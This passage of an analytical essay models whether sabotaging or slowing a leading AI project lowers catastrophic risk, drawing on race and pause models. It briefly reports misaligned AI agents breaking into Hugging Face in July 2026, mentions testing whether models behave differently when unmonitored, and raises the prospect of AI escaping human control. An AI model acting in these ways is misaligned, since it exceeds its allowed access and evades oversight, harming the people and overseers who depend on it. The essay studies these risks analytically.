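A restriction that slows every project by a year gives safety researchers another year. An attack on the leader may give them much less time, because the second project continues. If sabotage sets the leader back 12 months and the next project is two months behind, the first superintelligence arrives only about two months late, and a different project builds it. The delay might be somewhat longer if the second project had been learning from the leader.

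The gap between countries is wider. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. This is because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around these estimates. In the model, a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch up only if about 81% of its progress at first came from the leader. The leader's contribution shrinks as the gap closes. If these estimates are right, China would take the lead about a year after every American company halted.

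In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) is relatively favourable to a pause in which the leader voluntarily uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but if it exempts national security, it may push the work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it. An international ban can last longer still, but Bostrom worries that tight enforcement could make it permanent and that loose enforcement would leave AI development to covert programmes and the least cooperative states.

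### What people could do with the time

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not stop. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense then because the models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so safety researchers had little to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

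He thinks today's models are a far better subject. He believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if a slowdown delayed critical capabilities by even a year or two and researchers spent that time on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). The public would also have more time to decide how society should use AI. The AI Futures Project adds that governments could train auditors, and that companies could improve their security before they have much more dangerous models that others could steal.

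Slower progress may also bring more warnings while AI is still too weak to cause a disaster. Amodei changed his mind partly because of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but he fears that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the world learns to cope with AI partly by living with weaker systems, so a complete halt might produce fewer such warnings than slow progress.

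These arguments have gained support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. But few of the companies' leaders want a halt. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and let outside evaluators confirm it.

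All these proposals assume that a developer keeps its staff and computers while it slows down. A project recovering from sabotage may have neither computers nor attention to spare for safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) gives an example in which a laboratory that pauses and moves its research computers to safety work gains safety knowledge 2.16 times as fast as usual. If it uses all its computers to serve customers instead, it gains safety knowledge at half the usual rate. A month of delay can therefore yield over four times as much safety knowledge in the first case as in the second, and a saboteur has little influence over which case occurs.

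### When a month of delay is worth most

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists. Until then, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it and use it to help with the research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old rate. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it fully. The AI Futures Project also cares most about slowing down late, when the dangers are greater and AI can do more of the safety work.

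Gan gets a different answer from a formula for the value of a month's pause:

*v* = *mA* − *w*

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is all the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month. Gan applies this to an 18-month sprint from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Following an example by the AI Futures Project, he assumes the sprint carries a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed. A month's pause helps most at the start, when the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good.

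If safety research becomes three times as productive during the sprint, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies at the end, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves to about month 9. Waiting until then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at once, so when the pause starts matters much less than whether it happens. Gan's inputs are illustrative judgments. His sprint also begins with AI that is already more capable than today's, so his results don't support a pause years before that point.

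Sabotage is difficult to time. The most effective strikes on nuclear programmes came well before a bomb was close, but if Bostrom is right, the time gained by delaying an AI project that early is the least valuable.

### An invented example

Suppose three years of delay would cut the risk that superintelligence kills everyone on arrival from 20% to 14%, provided safety research continues. Bostrom's simplest model offers one way to decide whether that is worth the wait. He considers only people alive today, who have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, it cures ageing and most diseases, and they can expect about 1,400. If it goes badly, they die. The delay that gives them the longest expected lives is

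*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching now, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). A fall from 20% to 14% in three years makes *r* about 0.119, and the best delay comes out at about 17 months. Three years turns out to be almost exactly as good as no delay at all. About 7% of people would die while waiting, so the share who live to benefit is 0.93 × 0.86, or 80%, the same as with an immediate launch.

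But the model probably makes waiting look worse than it is. It applies the same death rate to everyone, though deaths are concentrated among the old. Bostrom himself puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which comes to about 186 million in three years, or a little over 2% of the world's population. With that figure, about 84% would live to benefit, and the three-year delay would be clearly better than launching at once.

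Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, since they would lose everything to extinction but very little to a three-year delay. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out. In a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that other important factors affect which timeline would be best. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

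Suppose the delay comes from sabotage, and the project responds by working in secret and ending outside testing. If that adds 8 percentage points to the risk, the total is 22%, higher than the original 20%, and the project finishes three years later. If the staff spend those years rebuilding and do no safety research, the risk is 28%.

The saboteur can't be sure that the project will go secret. If the probability of secrecy is *q* and safety research continues, the expected risk is 14 + 8*q* per cent, so the delay reduces risk only if *q* is below 75%. This threshold depends heavily on the 8 points, which are an invented figure. If losing outside testing added fewer than 6 points, the delay would reduce risk even if secrecy were certain. If it added 16, the threshold would fall to 37.5%. Nobody has measured how much outside testing reduces the risk of catastrophe, or how much three more years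 of safety research would.

### Unused computing power

Factories can keep making chips while a restriction stops developers from using them to train better models. When the restriction ends, developers may have so much spare computing power that AI advances faster than it would have without the restriction. Researchers call this surplus an overhang, or "dry tinder". It is mainly a problem for general restrictions, because after an attack on one company, the others keep using their chips. If the attack is a bombing, it also destroys some of the target's chips.

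How much an overhang matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the pause. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, stored chips could cause one and greatly raise the risk.

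Spare computing power can also make a project safer. In Gan's example, computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that would have used half of its computing power can wait a year, follow the same path with an eighth, and put much of the rest into safety research. The difficulty is getting the laboratory to hold back when it could go faster.

Gan also considers a laboratory that doesn't hold back, and assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start of the sprint still lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the laboratory then spends less time at the dangerous levels of capability. This result assumes that moving up a level quickly is no more dangerous than moving up slowly. If fast jumps are more dangerous, because people have less time to notice and fix problems, a pause could raise the risk instead. Amodei's main reason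 for wanting to slow down is that AI may improve faster than people can learn to understand and control it, which suggests that speed is dangerous.

Growing computing power also makes an international pause harder to sustain. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. A follower that starts cheating after two years needs less than six, because it has many more chips. The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond. Closer monitoring can compensate, but eventually it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two governments. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The full pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years. *AI 2040* acknowledges the problem and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which chips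 made since the deal would be destroyed if it collapsed. Each side would have to trust that the destruction would happen.

### Who would control the singleton

The value of a delay has so far depended on the risk of an accident, but a suppressor may care more about who ends up in control. A government that fears domination by a rival gains little if the rival takes over three years later with a safer AI. A slowdown that preserves the ranking of projects doesn't help that government either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei supports a slower pace for safety but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

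People who expect to control a singleton may also want less delay than everyone else. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Concern about who controls the AI can easily outweigh concern about accidents. Suppose a suppressor gives a future under the leading project a score of 40, a future under its rival 100, and a catastrophe 0. Leaving the leader alone, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, scores 0.80 × 40 = 32. Sabotage that raises the risk to 22%, whichever project wins, scores about 32.1 if it gives the rival even a 2% chance of finishing first. A suppressor who gives the rival a score of 10 should leave the leader alone, because the same sabotage makes a catastrophe more likely and might put someone worse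 in charge.

A long delay can change who controls the leading project even if that project stays ahead. Over three years, a company may replace its chief executive, or a country its government. Who is in charge matters only if people remain in control of the AI. If the AI might escape their control, every faction has a reason to want it built carefully, even by a project it would prefer to see lose.

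## How a smaller lead changes the incentive to be safe

How carefully a project builds its AI may depend on how far ahead it is. A project with an eight-month lead can spend six months on extra testing and still finish first. If sabotage sets it back by six months, the same tests would let its rival finish first. When suppression closes only part of the gap, a singleton may still form, and the project that creates it may have felt it had no time for precautions.

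Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built several models of races in which taking precautions slows a competitor down. The players in these models can't attack one another, so the simplest way to represent sabotage is to lower the leader's capability and see what changes.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

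A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. The rival would then win, and its expected value would be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*. So it holds back as long as

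(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. This matches the formula in the paper. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) get the same result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* when they remove luck from a more general model.

### A setback measured in months

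Suppose that building the AI with every precaution takes ten months longer than building it with none, so a lead of 0.4 is four months. Suppose also that enmity is 0.8, so each team values a rival's safe success at only 0.2. The table shows what happens when sabotage sets the leader back by different amounts.

| Setback to the original leader | Who is then ahead | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
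|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original leader, by 4 months | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 months | Original leader, by 2 months | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 months | Neither | 0 | 100% |
| 8 months | Rival, by 4 months | 0.5 | 50% |
| 9 months | Rival, by 5 months | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 12 months | Rival, by 8 months | 1 | 0% |

Attacking the leader makes a disaster less likely here only if it sets the leader back by more than twice its original lead, because the rival then has a longer lead than the leader had before the attack. A smaller setback makes a disaster more likely. A suppressor who doesn't know the size of the lead can't tell how hard to strike.

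The rival may want to sabotage the leader even when doing so makes a disaster more likely. Without sabotage, the rival's expected value is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If it sets the leader back six months, it gains a two-month lead, chooses a safety level of 0.25 and has an expected value of 0.25. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%, but the rival is better off, provided that the attack uses few of its resources and the victim doesn't retaliate.

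Enmity matters as much as the lead. If a two-month setback also raises enmity from 0.8 to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 instead of 0.25. If the two sides instead lowered enmity to 0.4, a two-month lead would produce as much safety as a four-month lead does at 0.8. A general restriction that delays both teams by the same number of months doesn't change the lead, so it doesn't change the leader's safety.

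The risks in the table are far too high to be forecasts. They follow from assuming that a leader trades safety for speed at a fixed rate and has no other reason to hurry or slow down. The useful result is the direction of the change, which depends on what each team knows.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions: teams know every team's capability, only their own, or no team's, including their own. A team can know exactly how many researchers and chips it has and still not know its own capability, because it may not know how hard the problem is.

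The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill counts for more than recklessness. If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *e* is enmity. A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Both safety levels are capped at 1. With enmity at 0.8 and μ at 2, the overall risks of disaster are as follows.

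| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 27% | 60% |
| Everyone's | 35% | 60% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, strong teams also take risks if the top two are closely matched.

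The effect of sabotage therefore depends on who finds out about it. If two teams know each other's capability, a two-month setback lowers the leader's safety by 0.25. If each knows only its own, the same setback lowers the victim's safety by 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, and leaves the rival's unchanged. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and nobody notices the attack, neither changes its precautions. A corrupted training run that looks like bad luck may do less harm to safety than a strike on a data centre, because the whole industry learns from the strike that the leader has lost ground.

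Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify this by letting luck affect the race. In their model, a team's chance of winning depends on the difference in performance, *k* = *c* − *s*:

chance of winning = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A performance advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98% chance if *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues in effect assume that *m* is infinite. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team gains little from cutting corners if the result is mostly luck. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge helps more often than it hurts, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard.

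If AI progress still depends heavily on unpredictable insights, losing two months should affect the leader's precautions less than the first table suggests. The loss should matter more near the end, when the remaining steps are clear and each month counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the atomic bomb project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the Americans could forecast well how much longer the work would take. Spending rose sharply and, by their account, the share spent on safety fell.

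A project's beliefs about its lead can matter more than the lead itself. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A project recovering from sabotage could similarly overestimate its rival's progress and give up precautions that it still had time to take.

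### Laggards with a reason to gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a wider gap can be less safe, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it is always at least as safe. In the 2022 model, two states move up at random through three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the greatest chance of causing a disaster. A weaker version that it understands better is safer, and at the third level the risk disappears. If there is a disaster, both states receive a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner receives 0 and the loser receives −*e*.

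Catching up can make the race safer, because a state that is behind has only immature technology and must deploy something it barely understands if it wants a chance of winning soon. In one of the paper's examples, each such attempt carries an 11% risk of disaster, while a laggard that has caught up can deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1%. If enmity is high and the immature technology has a decent chance of success, the laggard gambles, and the leader may take more risk too in order to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

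If enmity is moderate or the immature technology works badly, the laggard waits, and when it catches up, the race becomes more dangerous. Greater enmity never makes the race safer.

The case in which a close race is safer may not apply when suppression is what makes the race close. Stafford and colleagues compare a gap with a tie in which the laggard has risen to the leader's level of knowledge. Sabotage that destroys the leader's knowledge produces a tie at the lower level, where both states have only the immature technology. The safety benefit in their comparison came from the laggard's added knowledge, which sabotaging the leader does not provide.

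The paper raises the possibility that other countries could make a race safer by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But it warns against reading this as general advice, and suggests that reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to deploy may work better.

### Why the second competitor matters most

An attack on the leader can also change how many projects have a realistic chance of winning. In the table above, going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely in every information condition. (When teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can reduce the risk.)

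In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds that a race between two players is the most dangerous. Each player in the model chooses how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if any player loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest choice, so a player that is more careful than its rivals hurts its own chance of winning without reducing the risk. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, which depends on the player that most wants to win.

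In his worked example, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (*N*²/(*N* − 1)) × (1 + π/*N*)/(απ)]

where *N* is the number of players, π is the value of winning to the most reckless player compared with the cost of a catastrophe, and α is how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. With π at 0.1 and α at 3, the probability is 6.7% for two players, 4.5% for five and 2.6% for ten. With α at 30, it is 42%, 32% and 21%. A single developer has nobody to beat and takes no risk. Each additional competitor after the second makes it less likely that a small loosening of restrictions will decide who wins, while extinction is just as bad for a player however many others die too.

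Sabotage that brings another project into contention weakens the incentive to be safe most when the leader previously had no real competition, and it makes little difference when several projects were already level.

The formula also suggests that the leader may be the wrong project to suppress. If π is 0.3 for one of three players and 0.1 for the other two, and α is 3, the probability of catastrophe is about 15%. Removing the reckless player cuts it to 6.7%, but removing one of the cautious players raises it to about 16%. However, the model gives all players the same opportunities, so it can't show what happens when one starts with a lead.

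A later paper co-written by Polborn, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches a different conclusion about the effect of the number of firms. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as others enter.

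The difference may come from what each model assumes a project gives up for safety. In the earlier model, a restriction only makes the technology weaker, but in the later one, safety uses staff and computers that could have sped up development. The later assumption seems closer to the choice an AI company faces when dividing its computing power. If so, an attack that brings three or four projects level with the leader may be worse than an attack that does this for only one.

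### The decision to accelerate

Governments may face a cruder choice than how many precautions to take. RAND, an American research organisation, published a model with only two options. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each of two countries choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. One country's expected payoffs are:

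| Its own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

Against a rival that keeps to the baseline, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much more winning is worth than losing. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, so the left side is 12. If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both end up with 60, but each would have had 70 if neither had accelerated. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is 15, neither wants to accelerate first, but each would still follow the other, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other not to accelerate.

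In the model, both countries start level, so there is no lead for sabotage to reduce. But the same calculation works for unequal countries, and each side gains most from accelerating when the race is close. Suppose the leader has a 95% chance of winning at the baseline pace and 98% if it accelerates. The extra three points are worth only 1.8, less than the 10 it would give up to accelerate, so it keeps to the baseline pace. If sabotage brings it level with its rival, accelerating raises its chance from 50% to 70%. That gain is worth 12, so it accelerates.

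Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided that a country gets a higher payoff in the meantime from keeping to the baseline than from accelerating alone. With the numbers above and *c* at 10, the baseline payoff has to be at least 2 higher per round if the chance of AGI arriving is 50%, but only about 0.22 higher if it is 10%. A general restriction that pushes AGI further into the future could therefore reduce racing. But the baseline may not have the higher payoff, because a company that accelerates could also have better products to sell along the way.

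The fixed cost *c* is one of the model's weaker assumptions. Once the rival has accelerated, a country incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so accelerating adds no further cost. The paper acknowledges that the danger might be greater if both accelerate, which would give the second country a reason to hold back.

### Models in which the leader can pause

In September 2026, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models whether companies might slow down without government orders. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a steady rate that the firms don't control. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows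 the further above it that firm is. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, only a more cautious pattern can last, in which the follower races and the leader may go some way past the threshold but then stops until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they advance together with the threshold. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. In one example, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits if it races at once and 0.3396 if it first lets the rival catch up, so the more careful choice lowers its value by less than 2%.

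The model does not include sabotage, and Fudenberg and Koh mention threats against data centres only as a proposal made by others. Adding a setback to the model would have two effects. A firm above the safety threshold creates danger even while it pauses, so destroying some of its capability would reduce the danger immediately, unless a rival was just behind. A smaller lead would also make the leader more willing to wait, because it would have less advantage to lose. Both effects are contrary to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*.

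The two models also differ on the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know too much about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The first model is a single contest in which teams can't react to each other. In the second, each firm can watch its rival and speed up if the rival cheats, which seems closer to how AI companies behave. Sabotage that drives a project into secrecy would make it harder for rivals to detect cheating and respond.

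*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the older result. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The incentive to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. When one is far ahead and fears a loss of control, it may pause while the other races. Sabotage that narrows the gap could then end the leader's pause. But if both states consider a loss of control costly enough, pausing is rational for both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes this last result with a model in which rivals deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

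The leader may also be able to sabotage its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if each side can disrupt the other, both slow down, so the lead may not shrink. Whether the threat of sabotage would restrain a leader in advance is a separate question.

### Would the leader have used its lead for safety?

In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety, up to the maximum, because the lead has no other use. A real company might use its lead to win customers or get further ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the harm that one developer's risks impose on others, and the contest itself. A longer lead could relieve the pressure from the contest, but it would not make an impatient leader more patient. If the leader was not going to use its lead for safety,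 sabotage that shortens the lead does not take away any safety work.

The first atomic test shows that a comfortable lead doesn't always make a project slow down. As Stafford and colleagues recount, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for going ahead. The Americans still went ahead with the test in July 1945, although Germany, the only competitor they feared, had surrendered two months earlier and the next country to test a bomb was four years behind. This doesn't prove that they were reckless, because they were still at war with Japan and their calculations had made the danger look remote.

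GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some AI companies' safety frameworks allow them to lower their protections if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker protections. If sabotage helped a less careful rival catch up, such a clause could let the leader lower its protections too. However, the clause depends on a rival's release rather than on a narrow lead, and a company that is allowed to lower its protections may not do so.

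### If one project is careless

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same attitude to risk. Suppose instead that one team chooses a safety level of 0.2 whatever its rival does, while the other responds as before. The original lead is again four months, and enmity is 0.8.

| Setback to the original leader | Both teams respond to each other | The leader is careless | The rival is careless |
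|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% risk | 80% risk | 40% risk |
| 2 months | 75% risk | 80% risk | 60% risk |
| 9 months | 37.5% risk | 30% risk | 80% risk |

If the leader is careless, a small setback does no harm because the leader was already taking few precautions, and a large one lets a more careful team take over. If the rival is careless, any setback to the leader raises the risk, and overwhelming sabotage doubles it. A suppressor therefore needs to know which project is more careful as well as which is ahead. Outsiders may find carefulness harder to judge than capability, which they can at least test in released models.

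### When safety work pays for itself

In the models, safety is mostly a disadvantage to the developer, but some safety measures make AI more useful. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that developers need their systems to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. For example, few customers would want an agent that deletes their files. Abraham and colleagues write that minor accidents caused by haste could also provoke a public backlash and slow a country down.

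Suppose the model in *Racing to the Precipice* is changed so that each unit of safety reduces performance by only a fraction *q* of a unit, because safety work makes up for the rest. The leader can then choose a safety level of Δ/(*qe*) without falling behind. In the original example, where *q* is a half, the leader can be completely safe with a four-month lead, and a two-month setback cuts its safety to 0.5. If *q* is a quarter, it can stay completely safe even after the setback.

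But companies already have a commercial reason to do safety work that improves their products. A company whose lead is shrinking is more likely to cut the safety work that doesn't, such as spending a month checking whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored. If most of the protection against catastrophe comes from work of that kind, *q* is close to 1 for the safety work that matters most.

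## Why a threatened project might rush

A project whose lead is shrinking may cut safety work because a rival could finish first. A project with no close rival might also rush if its managers expect somebody to destroy it before it is done. *Paths to singleton* warns about suppression attempts that are "initially unsuccessful", which suggests that the suppressor will try again. The managers would then have to finish before the next attempt without knowing when it will come.

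Hoffman doesn't explain why they would respond by neglecting safety. It would make sense if they believed that:

1. another attack is likely,
2. they can finish sooner by doing less safety work, and
3. nobody can stop the project once it has finished.

Managers who don't expect another attack have no such deadline. They may have mistaken the sabotage for an equipment fault, or the government behind it may no longer be in power. The lost time can still shrink their lead and make them less careful, but in response to their rivals rather than the saboteur.

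Cutting safety work doesn't always save time. A project that has lost its data centre may have to wait a year for new chips, and dismissing the safety team won't make them arrive sooner. A project that was already doing almost no safety work has little to cut. The temptation to cut safety work is greatest near the end, when the system already exists and only tests remain before its first use.

Finishing early protects a project only if the finished system can protect its owners. Hoffman assumes an established singleton would be willing and able to suppress any similar rival. An ordinary product offers no such protection. For example, the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. A company that expects such interference gains little from launching early, and a careless launch gives the government a better reason to step in. Managers have a strong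 reason to rush only if they think a decisive strategic advantage is within reach.

### An invented model

Suppose a project has built a superintelligent system and must decide how many years, *s*, to spend making it safe before launching it. The launch is safe with probability 1 − exp(−*s*/τ), where a larger τ means safety work takes longer to raise this probability. If τ is one year, the probability reaches 63% after one year of safety work and 86% after two.

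Meanwhile, opponents stop the project at a rate of *h* per year, so it survives *s* years with probability exp(−*hs*). A rate of 0.2 means an 18% chance that they stop it within a year, and a rate of 1 means a 63% chance. The managers care only about a safe launch. If opponents stop them or the launch is unsafe, they count the result as zero. They therefore choose *s* to maximise

exp(−*hs*) × [1 − exp(−*s*/τ)].

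Another month of safety work makes the launch safer but also gives opponents another month to strike. The best compromise is

*s* = τ ln(1 + 1/(*h*τ)),

and the launch is then safe with probability 1/(1 + *h*τ). With τ at one year, raising *h* from 0.2 to 1 cuts the time spent on safety from 1.79 years to 0.69. The probability that a launch is safe falls from 83% to 50%.

Those percentages apply only if the project reaches launch. The next table covers every outcome. In its last two rows, opponents can also attack during the two years of development before the safety work begins.

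| What opponents can attack | Rate *h* | They stop the project | Safe launch | Unsafe launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work only | 0.2 | 30% | 58% | 12% |
| Safety work only | 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Two years of development, then safety work | 0.2 | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Two years of development, then safety work | 1 | 93% | 3% | 3% |

If opponents can attack only during the safety work, the greater threat roughly doubles the chance of an unsafe launch. If they can also attack during development, the greater threat lowers that chance from about 8% to 3%, because the project rarely survives long enough to rush. The greater threat raises the chance of an unsafe launch when opponents have less than about eleven and a half months of development in which to attack, and lowers it when they have more.

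Suppression is therefore most likely to backfire when it starts late, which is also when opponents can best tell which project is leading. An early campaign is less likely to end in a reckless launch, but the time it gains is less useful if Bostrom is right that safety research goes fastest once AGI exists.

In this model, the threat makes an unsafe launch more likely only because the managers react by hurrying. If *h* rose to 1 and they still spent 1.79 years on safety, opponents would stop them 83% of the time, and the chance of an unsafe launch would be 3%. The managers hurry because doing so raises the chance of a safe launch from 14% to 25%. Opponents who strike without warning avoid this reaction, at least until the managers realise what is happening.

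A much stronger threat doesn't solve the problem if it covers only the safety work. As *h* rises, the managers launch sooner, and the chance of an unsafe launch climbs towards 37%. This assumes that they can launch the moment they decide to. If preparing a launch took a month, a strong enough threat would stop most projects during that month.

The managers rush this much because they consider defeat as bad as an unsafe launch. If they thought defeat was half as good as a safe launch, they would spend 1.39 years on safety even with *h* at 1, and the launch would have a 75% chance of being safe. Raising *h* from 0.2 to 1 would then increase the chance of an unsafe launch only from about 5% to 6%. People who would rather lose than cause a catastrophe are much less dangerous to threaten, but an attack may make them more determined not to lose to the attacker.

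The model leaves out rival projects. When opponents stop one project, another may carry on and launch something just as unsafe.

### Experiments on sabotage in contests

Economists have run experiments in which people compete for small prizes and can sabotage one another. These experiments are very different from an AI project, but they can show whether people who expect sabotage work faster or give up.

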